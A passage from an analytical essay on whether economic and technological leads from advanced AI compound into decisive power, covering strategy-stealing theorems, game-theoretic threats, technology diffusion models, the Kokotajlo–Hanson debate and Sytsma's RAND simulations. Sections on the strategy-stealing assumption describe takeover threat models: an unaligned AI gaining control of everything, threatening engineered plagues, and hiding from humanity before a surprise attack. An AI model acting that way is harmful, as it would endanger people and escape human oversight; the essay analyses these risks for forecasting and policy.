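| Coalition's share of the players | Expected share that the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| 49% | none |
| 51% | 50% |
| 65% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 85% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% |

A reader of Taylor's post found that no better guarantee is possible, because in some games a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can't get more than half of the prize. In one example, five players each write down a number from a very long list. Two players form a pair if they write the same number and nobody else does. Everyone in a pair gets an equal share of the prize, and if there are no pairs, all five players share it equally. If the players split into coalitions of two and three, the coalition of two can form a pair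 by agreeing on a number. The coalition of three can also form only one pair, so its third member doesn't help. Each coalition gets about half of the prize, although one has 60 percent of the players.

Taylor also shows that, for any number of players and any ε above zero, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half of the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε. In her example, players choose among at least 1/ε actions, and those who choose the most popular one share the prize. The majority picks an action at random and all its members take it. An outsider can only guess which action this is, so the outsiders' total expected share is at most ε.

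Strategy stealing therefore protects a large actor from a small one much better than the reverse. An actor with 51 percent can guarantee itself half in expectation, while its rival with 49 percent may get almost nothing. This is compatible with Davidson's claim that a bloc with just over half of world output could outgrow the rest. For two nearly equal rivals, the case for constant shares depends on equal returns to capital, and the theorems add little support.

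The guarantee is also about averages. If a lottery gave the whole world to one of a hundred equal groups, each group's expected share would be 1 percent, as the theorem requires, but one group would end up controlling everything. Even if people can match every strategy an AI has, the AI may still win. And if the people in the other 99 groups want different things, a victory by one of those groups may be little comfort to the rest.

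To use the theorem, a coalition must know its opponents' policy, which Taylor regards as a major difficulty. The best way to gain resources depends on where an actor is and what it already has, so the large coalition would need to copy its opponents' method for turning their situation into a plan. It isn't obvious how to infer that method from a rival's behavior. Spying need not favor the small side, even though a large coalition has more members who might leak its plans. The groups in the proof act independently, so each has to keep secrets only among as many people as the rival does.

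### Actors with less to lose

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In many of them, some goals are easier to pursue than others, so actors with those goals gain a larger share of control.

He considers the most important to be AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If every highly intelligent AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless for everyone else. The unaligned AI would then have a lasting advantage in effectiveness, which would be enough for it to eventually gain control of everything, even with e at zero.

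Human fragility is another problem. People have to stay alive to work out what they want and tell their AI systems to do it. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people rely on, without exposing itself to the same danger. Christiano notes that the AI could instead be more vulnerable than people, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure.

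If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival may not need to kill anyone, because changing the owner's mind is enough. The owner could talk to other people only under strict controls, but few people would want to live like that, and an AI with fixed goals doesn't need that protection.

Persuasion can also favor some goals over others. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to convince them of more subtle values. Supporters of the simple goal could then gain influence by arguing for it, and their opponents would have no equally good argument to use. He thinks this matters more than fragility because it could happen before AI systems become powerful. (He worries much less about values drifting from one generation to the next.)

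Threats may be the most direct way for a small actor to gain. Suppose actors with 1 percent of the world's resources want something different from the actors with the other 99 percent, and threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. The larger group can't copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but he can imagine it being a big one.

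An actor that doesn't care whether the world survives could also use productive technologies that others consider too dangerous. Christiano is less worried about this, because causing human extinction by accident seems much harder than causing it on purpose.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described an even more extreme competitor, which he compares to a swarm of locusts. It wants only to grow and consume, so it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would be reluctant to do the same, and the swarm would have no interest in a deal to slow down. Whether it would win depends on how much speed the extra fuel adds and how easily others can defend what they already hold.

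These advantages go to actors with unusual goals, whether they are ahead or behind. They could help an actor that is behind overtake the leader, so they are evidence against constant shares but only weak evidence that leads compound. A threat may even become less effective as it succeeds, since an actor that has won half of the world has more to lose by destroying it. By contrast, an actor with a better AI system keeps its advantage as it grows, so alignment is the more serious failure for anyone worried about decisive power.

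Christiano still considers the assumption a good approximation, but at least one reviewer drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. They disagree partly about how well people would coordinate, which matters because a majority that spends its time arguing will not use most of its strategies.

### When the total isn't fixed

A threat to destroy the world works because the players' shares don't have to add up to one. The computer engineer Wei Dai constructed a small game in which a player loses everything this way, even though the two players have equal resources.

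At most one of the two players can win. The first player values its own victory at 3, the second player's victory at 2, and both losing at 0. The second player values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. The first player starts with a button. If it presses the button, it has a 60 percent chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. It can also pass the button to the second player or surrender. If it passes, the second player has the same three choices, with a 60 percent chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

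If the second player gets the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it will press. The first player can predict this and compare its own options.

| First player's move | Result | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | The second player wins | 2 |
| Press | The first player wins with 60% probability | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | The second player presses and wins with 60% probability | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |

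The first player's best move is to surrender. It has the same button as its rival and the first chance to press it, but it would rather see the rival win than risk both of them losing. If it valued the rival's victory as little as the rival values the first player's, it would press the button and win 60 percent of the time. Because nobody presses the button, an outside observer would see a peaceful agreement and might not notice that willingness to take risks decided the outcome.

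People disagree about how often real competition resembles this game. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that once people had solved alignment, competition would be close to unit-sum for actors who care mainly about the long run. He reasons that nearly all the resources they want are in distant space, and that little anyone does now changes the total. He makes a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached.

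Dai replies that a race for those resources could use up much of what the racers are fighting over. In his example, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of its half to get there and wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. Each player's best choice is to burn a quarter of a galaxy, so they split the second galaxy equally and finish with three-quarters of a galaxy each. If they had agreed not to race, each would have finished with a whole galaxy.

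The race wastes a quarter of everything, but the two players still end up with equal shares. If one player started with 60 percent of the first galaxy, both would still burn the same amount, and that player's share of the total would fall to about 57 percent. So waste alone doesn't give the leader an advantage. Greenblatt doubts there would be much waste, because he expects a tiny fraction of an actor's resources to be enough to send out huge numbers of probes at close to the maximum speed.

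### Striking first

A reader of Christiano's post objected that copying an opponent is useless if the opponent can kill you. In a duel between two equally fast gunfighters, one who waits to copy the other will be shot before he can fire. Similarly, an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources might destroy nearly everyone else in a single attack.

Christiano had already answered a similar worry about strategies that people can't observe. He expects people to find a strategy by the same procedure their rival used, not by watching the rival and imitating it. His claim is about which strategies each side has from the beginning, as in gomoku, and either gunfighter could have decided to shoot first.

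This is a good reply when both sides know they are fighting each other. But as the same reader pointed out, an AI facing opponents with 99 percent of the world's resources would probably begin by hiding. People might have more than enough force to destroy it without knowing it existed, while the AI would know exactly where they were. Taylor's proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires the large coalition to know its opponents' policy.

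The reader guessed that with today's weapons, a hostile group with only 0.25 percent of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning. That guess isn't based on a calculation, and such a small group would have to survive any retaliation. But if attacking is nearly that easy, an actor's share of resources does little to predict its chances of winning, and a leader with 60 percent would have nearly as much to fear from a surprise attack as a follower with 40 percent.

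## The view that leads erode

A leader can lose its advantage simply because its rivals learn from what it does. A company that spends ten years developing a new kind of battery shows everyone that the battery is possible, and its engineers can take jobs elsewhere. People who expect leads to erode think that followers usually learn faster than leaders can pull away, and that most of what a leader knows comes from the wider economy, which its rivals can use too.

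### How far copying closes a gap

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described a simple model of a country that only copies. T is the leader's level of technology, which grows at a rate g, and A is the follower's level. The further behind the follower is, the more it has to copy, so its growth rate is

c × (T/A − 1)

where c measures how quickly it adopts what it lacks. Suppose g is 2 percent a year and c is 5 percent. A follower with a third of the leader's technology grows at 10 percent a year. It slows down as it gets closer, and once the leader is only 1.4 times as advanced, both grow at 2 percent and the ratio stops changing.

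Copying therefore limits a lead without removing it. If the leader had started only 10 percent ahead, the follower would have grown at 0.5 percent a year, and the lead would have widened until it reached the same 40 percent. If the follower also does research that adds 1.5 percentage points a year to its growth, the lead settles at 10 percent.

If AI raised g to 20 percent and copying got no faster, the leader would end up five times as advanced as a follower that only copies. If copying also became ten times faster, the leader would stay 40 percent ahead. To predict the size of the lead, we therefore need to know how much AI will speed up copying as well as discovery.

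### Countries that caught up and countries that didn't

Britain was the first country to industrialize, and it tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton machinery in an English mill, left for America in 1789 anyway and rebuilt the machines there from memory. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 9 percent of the world's output in 1870 and about 3 percent in 2001. Britain's output per person rose about sixfold over the same period, but its share of world output fell because other countries, many of them much larger, adopted the same technology.

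After the Second World War, several countries caught up much faster than Britain's early rivals had. In 1950, output per person was about a fifth of the American level in Japan, less than a tenth in South Korea, and about a twentieth in China. By 2022, Japan and South Korea had closed most of the gap. China had reached about $19,000 per person, according to Forethought, roughly a third of the American level. These countries could grow faster than the United States because they were adopting technologies that already existed.

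Technology also spreads sooner than it used to. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones. But they found that the gap in how much countries use a technology once it arrives has been widening. A country can get its first tractors within a few years while most of its farmers still plow with oxen decades later.

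The same delay leaves a larger gap when growth is faster, so a shorter delay doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. A follower six years behind a leader whose output doubles every year is much worse off than one 45 years behind a leader growing at 2 percent.

Some countries have hardly caught up. Around 1800, Britain's output per person was roughly five times that of Mali, and today it is about 25 times. In Nelson and Phelps's model, c depends on how educated the population is, so a country with few schools may copy very slowly. New machines also need reliable electricity and people who can repair them. Where wages are low, a machine may cost more than the workers it would replace.

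Mali's experience shows that technology doesn't spread everywhere by itself. It is weaker evidence on whether a leader can reach decisive power, because the leader has to outgrow its strongest rivals, which are usually the ones best able to copy it. Since 1950, the United States has pulled further ahead of many poor countries, while its lead over China has shrunk.

### Innovation in many small pieces

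In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argues against a single winner because most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Improvements that help with a wide range of tasks are rare and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so he doubts that one project could find an insight that makes its system much better at all of them. AI Impacts reports that he makes a similar point about academic research, where, judging by citations, no field gets most of its progress from a few very important papers.

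In a passage from *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Hanson writes that most economic progress does not come from basic research and most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He also thinks that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research. In his view, a small team that hoped to take over the world would have to become better at innovation, or at theft, than everyone else combined, when everyone else would have AI systems too.

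Hanson finds some support for this view in the three largest past accelerations of growth, which followed the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Other primates couldn't copy what made humans successful, but people who were late to adopt farming or industry still gained a great deal. Hanson concludes that each acceleration spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that all three came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Three cases are few, and he calls them only a "useful, if weak" guide. He put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

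Hanson also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that differences in design would keep AI projects from sharing improvements. He replied that new technologies start out in many styles and then converge on a few standard ones, after which sharing becomes easy. In his view, "loners who start all over from scratch" rarely beat established groups that share. Today's large language models are similar to one another, which fits Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's.

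But his argument is much stronger against a small team than against a large company. If progress consists of thousands of small discoveries, luck averages out, and each project's share of the discoveries roughly matches its share of the research. A team that does 0.1 percent of the world's AI research will make about 0.1 percent of the discoveries, while a company that does 30 percent will make about 30 percent and may be able to keep them to itself.

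### The price of secrecy

A company that keeps its best system secret gives up revenue it could have spent on chips and researchers, and has to rely on investors or on sales of a weaker system. A rival that sells everything may soon be able to afford more research than the company that was ahead.

Small actors lose the most, relative to their size, by cutting themselves off. Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year, the rest of the world produces $99 trillion, and each side gains $100 billion by trading with the other. Trade adds 10 percent to the country's output but only about 0.1 percent to everyone else's, so the country would lose proportionally far more if it stopped trading to protect its secrets. The percentages become equal only when the country produces half of the world's output, which is also Davidson's threshold for outgrowing the rest of the world.

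Secrecy makes sense only for an actor that is already very large or that expects the race to end before it runs out of money.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

Christiano once said he expects the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Many people inferred that no single project would pull far ahead, because many countries and companies shared in the growth of the Industrial Revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) accepted Christiano's prediction but still put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

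Kokotajlo points out that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that later ships soon made those steamships obsolete. He thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. Kokotajlo, who notes that he is not a historian, concludes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Winning battles is easier than governing the losers, though, and an army from the future would soon need fuel and ammunition that nobody in 1910 could make. Still, if a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times faster. Leads of that length are common in technology.

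Hanson would object that a project can't take over the world unless it innovates faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model in which each project publishes or hoards each of its discoveries. Every project can use all public discoveries and its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets knows the most, even if it makes only a small part of the world's progress. He expects its lead to grow, because knowing more helps it discover more.

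Spies and leaks can also erode the lead. Kokotajlo expects these to increase much less than tenfold, because people will still work in ordinary companies and governments. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Britain failed to protect its industrial secrets, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does.

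The Soviet comparison may overstate how well secrecy protects a lead in AI. Spies could steal the design of a bomb, but they couldn't steal the reactors and plants that produced its plutonium and uranium. Someone who steals an AI model's files has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. The thief would still lack the leader's next model, so how much the theft helps depends on how quickly models go out of date.

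Kokotajlo thinks money would be less of a problem than Hanson's argument suggests. At the time, the AI company DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company covered the losses. A leading project could perhaps survive this way for five years without selling its discoveries.

In his example, the leading companies stop publishing, and the leader is a year ahead of the next company. Leaks and spies then cut that lead to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers actually give 5 to 50 years. The low end of that range is far below the 30 years he thinks a leader needs.

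### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he says none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and both gain 10 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. Then progress speeds up tenfold and the leader gains 100 ideas a year. It discovers 10 of these itself and keeps them secret, while the other 90 come from public research that the rival can also use. After a year, the leader is 40 ideas ahead, but the rival now gains 90 ideas a year, so it is only a little over five months behind.

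The leader has increased its lead in ideas by a third and lost 85 percent of its lead in time. In Kokotajlo's analogy, a decisive lead is 30 years of progress at the old pace, or about 300 ideas, and the leader is far short of that. He compares the two projects to cars with a strong wind behind them, where most of the front car's acceleration comes from the wind, which pushes the other car just as hard.

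How much this matters depends on how much of the progress the leader makes itself and keeps secret. The table below assumes that the leader still gains 100 ideas a year in total and that the rival has no secrets of its own.

| Ideas the leader discovers and keeps each year | Lead after one year | Lead after three years | Time until the lead is 300 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 27 years |
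| 30 | 60 | 120 | 9 years |
| 50 | 80 | 180 | 5.4 years |
| 90 | 120 | 300 | 3 years |

If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader could keep its three-year lead. Suppose a project speeds up to 100 ideas a year once it has enough ideas. When the leader reaches that point, its rival is still gaining 10 ideas a year and needs three more years to reach it. By then the leader is 300 ideas ahead, as Kokotajlo's original argument requires. But the leader can't bring this about alone, because its rivals would have to stop publishing too. Every project would also lose the 90 public ideas a year, so progress might never speed up that much.

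A larger speedup helps the leader more. If progress became 100 times faster, the leader would gain 1,000 ideas a year, and keeping a tenth of them would put it 300 ahead in 2.7 years. That much progress would have taken 270 years at the old pace. AI might reach its limits well before making that much progress, and a lead of 300 ideas might matter less after so many other ideas had changed the world.

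Kokotajlo still thinks that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. In this model, that company would need nine years if progress were 10 times faster and about 11 months if it were 100 times faster. His new claim is therefore plausible mainly near the top of Christiano's range, unless the company increases its share of the research. It might attract the best researchers and most of the investment, or lobby for rules that slow its competitors.

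He also stands by his claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough and that such leads are common, but he gave up the claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping one. In a comment below the review, he wrote that the correction "leads to something close to the opposite conclusion" when many projects share in the progress. He still thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely than in earlier accelerations, because research may speed up much more than spying and leaks do. In Nelson and Phelps's model, that would mean a large rise in g and a small one in c.

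The disagreement with Christiano also turned out to be smaller than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerates. He has doubts about smaller actors such as companies. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one from within.

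### Selling AI to other countries

If Christiano is right about major powers, technology diffusion between countries matters more than diffusion between companies. Davidson considers such diffusion in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world and expects a lot of it by default. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time. When a company sells access to a model, customers can also train their own models on its answers, and buyers of a robot or a chip can take it apart.

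He thinks AI would also spread physical technology, because AI systems need factories and workers, and most of these are outside the leading country. Suppose the United States develops AGI first. American companies could earn a great deal by selling its services to German manufacturers. German workers would follow the AI's instructions to build advanced robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would then build more. Most of the new machines would end up outside the United States, even though it had the best AI.

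This would reduce America's share of the world's factories, but not necessarily its share of control. If one American company had a monopoly on AGI, it could charge the Germans nearly everything they gained and perhaps use the money to buy their factories. If several companies competed for German customers, the Germans might keep most of the gains. Davidson also wonders whether American companies could tell their AI systems not to help foreigners copy the technology. A German government that noticed this could switch to another supplier, if there was one.

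Davidson replies to the diffusion objection that a well-coordinated leader could prevent much of the diffusion by restricting sales, though it would lose some output of its own. But Chinese companies might make any sales that the American government blocked. Many Americans would also object to making their own country and other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance.

He can imagine the United States making the effort if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their existing export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. Technology would still spread among the allies, so the bloc could pull ahead of its rivals while the United States lost ground to the bloc's other members.

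## The view that the outcome depends on which feedbacks are stronger

A leader can use its success to get further ahead while its rivals copy it. Davidson expects leaders to pull away after AGI if they can limit copying, while Hanson expects copying and sharing to keep rivals close. Sytsma's February 2026 model for RAND includes both processes and gives conditions under which a lead grows or shrinks.

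The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which could be one country or an alliance. Both have AGI.

### The gaps and what changes them

Sytsma tracks the gaps between the two blocs instead of their absolute sizes. Four gaps determine how much richer the leader is:

- Δx is the gap in technology, meaning how productive each unit of labor is, whether a person or an AI system supplies it.
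- Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labor the economy uses.
- Δh is the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity available to run AI.
- Δκ is the gap in all other capital, such as machines and buildings.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a leader with 3 times as much as the follower has 9 times as much after one doubling and 81 times as much after two.

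The income gap, Δy, combines the others:

Δy = 0.3 × Δκ + 0.7 × (Δx + Δz)

The 0.3 is capital's share of income, which has stayed near that level in rich countries for decades. Three equations then give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

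The τ term applies only when Δz is larger than Δh. λx, λz and λh are each a single number.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
| λx | The technology gap's effect on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
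| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: how much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

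A λ of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years if nothing else affects it. Sytsma based λz on the spread of smartphones and λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centers. He had no precedent for β and ρ, so he let them range from no effect to a very strong one.

For a small lead, λx is roughly e × g − c, where e is the exponent in the growth rule, g is the growth rate of technology, and c is the speed of copying in Nelson and Phelps's model. If e is 1, g is 2 percent and c is 5 percent, λx is −0.03 and the lead slowly erodes. If AI raised g to 20 percent and copying got no faster, λx would be 0.15 and the lead would grow. If copying also became ten times faster, λx would be −0.30 and the lead would erode ten times as fast as in the first case.

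### Hardware and capital

Sytsma divides the model into four cases, according to whether hardware is slack or binding and whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly.

The leader can run as much AI as it wants when hardware is slack, but only as much as its chips and power supply allow when hardware is binding. Δh therefore replaces Δz in the formulas for technology and income in the binding case. A leader often begins with enough hardware and runs short as AI spreads through its economy, so the same lead can move from the slack case to the binding one.

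When capital adjusts quickly, investors immediately build the factories and machines that the leader's better technology can use. When it adjusts slowly, only 70 percent of the eventual log gap in income appears at first. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, half of the remaining gap takes about ten years to appear. Slow adjustment delays the leader's gains but doesn't change whether a lead eventually grows or shrinks.

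### Growing leads without an intelligence explosion

If λx is positive, a technological lead tends to increase itself, and the gap between the blocs grows in all four cases. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. His more original result is that a lead can grow even when λx is negative, that is, when copying would close the technology gap if nothing else widened it.

With slack hardware, this happens when

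βρ > λx × λz

Sytsma calls this loop the *development flywheel*. Better AI spreads further through the economy, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. The left side is the strength of this loop, and the right side is the combined strength of the forces that close the two gaps.

With binding hardware, a lead grows when

βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

Here the leader spends its extra income on chips and power plants, which let it run more AI, learn more and earn more. A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also hold back a follower that can't afford to build as much. If the leader had 100 times the follower's income and spent a tenth of it on hardware, its hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire income.

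In both conditions, the left side divided by the right works like k in Fermi's reactor.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several archetypes, which are sets of parameter values that represent different expectations about AI. In a "scaling wall", progress stalls and followers catch up. In a "stable gap", copying and learning are both moderate. In a "development flywheel", copying is fast and learning is very strong. All three have a negative λx.

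| Archetype | Slack hardware: βρ and λxλz | Log gap | Binding hardware: βμ and λx(λh + μ) | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | halves in 4 years | 0.0005 < 0.06 | halves in 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | doubles in 5 years | 0.01 < 0.015 | halves in 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | doubles in 1 year | 0.09 > 0.02 | doubles in 4.5 years |

The times come from Sytsma's equations with fast capital. They apply after the head start has faded, when the slowest-fading or fastest-growing part makes up most of the gap.

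The gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. If there were hardware to spare, the leader would pull away. But the leader's deployment gap soon outgrows its hardware gap, and its lead then shrinks so slowly that an observer might not notice the change over 20 years. In the development flywheel, the same shortage slows the lead's growth but doesn't stop it.

The stable gap is also close to the threshold for a growing lead. If β and μ were each a fifth larger, the condition for a growing lead would hold even with hardware as a binding constraint (0.0144 against 0.0135), but the log gap would take almost 190 years to double. A lead can therefore satisfy Sytsma's condition without giving anyone decisive power within a human lifetime.

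### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of head start and capital speed. In each run, he drew each uncertain value at random from a range, with every value in the range equally likely. He recorded whether the gap between the leader and the follower was growing or shrinking, and whether the leader became 100 times as rich within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead.

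| Head start | Capital | Gap shrinks | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

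A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap shrinks, because whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on the strength of the feedbacks, not on the lead's size. The size does affect how long the leader takes to become 100 times as rich.

The longer head starts are not small. Before any feedback, an average head start of three months puts the leader about 13 percent ahead in technology, while an average of 24 months makes its technology 2.7 times as good. But even with the three-month average, about four in ten leaders became 100 times as rich.

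In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λx was positive. Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware. Only two depended on the pure development flywheel, because a leader whose AI use grew that fast usually ran short of hardware. Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

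### What the simulations can tell us

About half of all runs ended in a hundredfold gap, but this isn't the probability of such a gap, because the share depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so he could expect 62.5 percent of the draws, or about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, to be positive. No lead can shrink when λx is positive, so all the shrinking gaps must come from the other 1,500 or so runs. Splitting the published totals this way gives very different results for the two groups.

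| | λx positive (about 2,500 runs) | λx negative (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap shrinks | 0% | 56% |
| Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| Gap reaches 100-fold | 78% | 5% |

Someone who gave λx only a one-in-ten chance of being positive, and accepted everything else, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent. The simulations show how much depends on λx, but to estimate its value we need evidence about how AI leads have changed over time.

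Sytsma's upper limit for λx also depends heavily on guesses. He starts from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If only the leader automated its research and this made progress four times as fast, the leader's growth rate would be 4.2 a year higher. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup after rivals copy its advances. This gives a limit of 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth of the speedup, the limit would be 0.21.

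Another problem with this calculation is that 0.53 is the speed at which the gap widens, whereas λx is multiplied by the existing gap to get that speed. The two agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. If the leader is 10 percent ahead, a λx of 0.5 widens the gap about a tenth as fast as the calculation implies. If its technology is 100 times as good, the gap widens more than four times as fast as implied. So the upper limit may understate how quickly a small lead grows at first and greatly overstate its growth later.

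Sytsma counts runs with a growing gap as decisive economic advantages even if the gap stayed below a hundredfold, but they deserve less attention than that classification suggests. After 20 years, the leader in these runs was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. His definition also requires the follower to be unable to restore the balance with any feasible policy, and a follower with three-quarters of the leader's income would still have many options.

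### When the follower acts late

Sytsma also asked what a follower could do once it was far behind. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader became five times as rich as the follower, and changed the values to represent one of two policies.

*Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into infrastructure. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, makes hardware shortages 40 percent more restrictive, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The medium version cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

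| Policy, started at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided by year 20, λx positive | The same, λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if λx was positive and 6.9 years if λx was negative. Some of the successes may also be delays, since Sytsma only checked whether the leader had become 100 times as rich by year 20.

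Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma modeled it as weak. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, while the average positive draw was 0.25, so in most of those runs the leader's technological growth remained self-reinforcing. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more would do better, but Sytsma doesn't estimate how much a real policy could slow it.

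It is also doubtful whether a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could carry out strong denial. To restrict an economy five times its size, it would need to control something the leader can't quickly replace, such as ASML's chipmaking machines.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with a positive λx support this, since strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower started early enough, but far fewer if it waited. The runs with a negative λx support it less. In those runs, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

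### Large gaps, human labor and control

Sytsma assumes that each feedback keeps the same strength however large the gap becomes, whereas in Nelson and Phelps's model, copying gets stronger as the gap grows. The two formulas give nearly the same result for a small lead, but if the leader's technology were 100 times as good, the follower would catch up more than 20 times as fast in Nelson and Phelps's model as in Sytsma's. Sytsma acknowledges that stronger copying at large gaps would make growing leads less common and stop them from growing forever. He expects them to level off at a very large size that depends on the strength of copying. His assumption could also overstate copying at large gaps, because countries that are far behind, like Mali, often copy slowly.

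He also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption. He finds that if people and AI can still replace each other fairly well, AI deployment adds less to income while people do much of the work, but this effect fades as AI takes over. Suppose AI already supplies nine times as much labor as people do. If the two are perfect substitutes, 1 percent more AI raises total effective labor by 0.9 percent. If they are easy but imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, it raises total effective labor by 0.75 percent.

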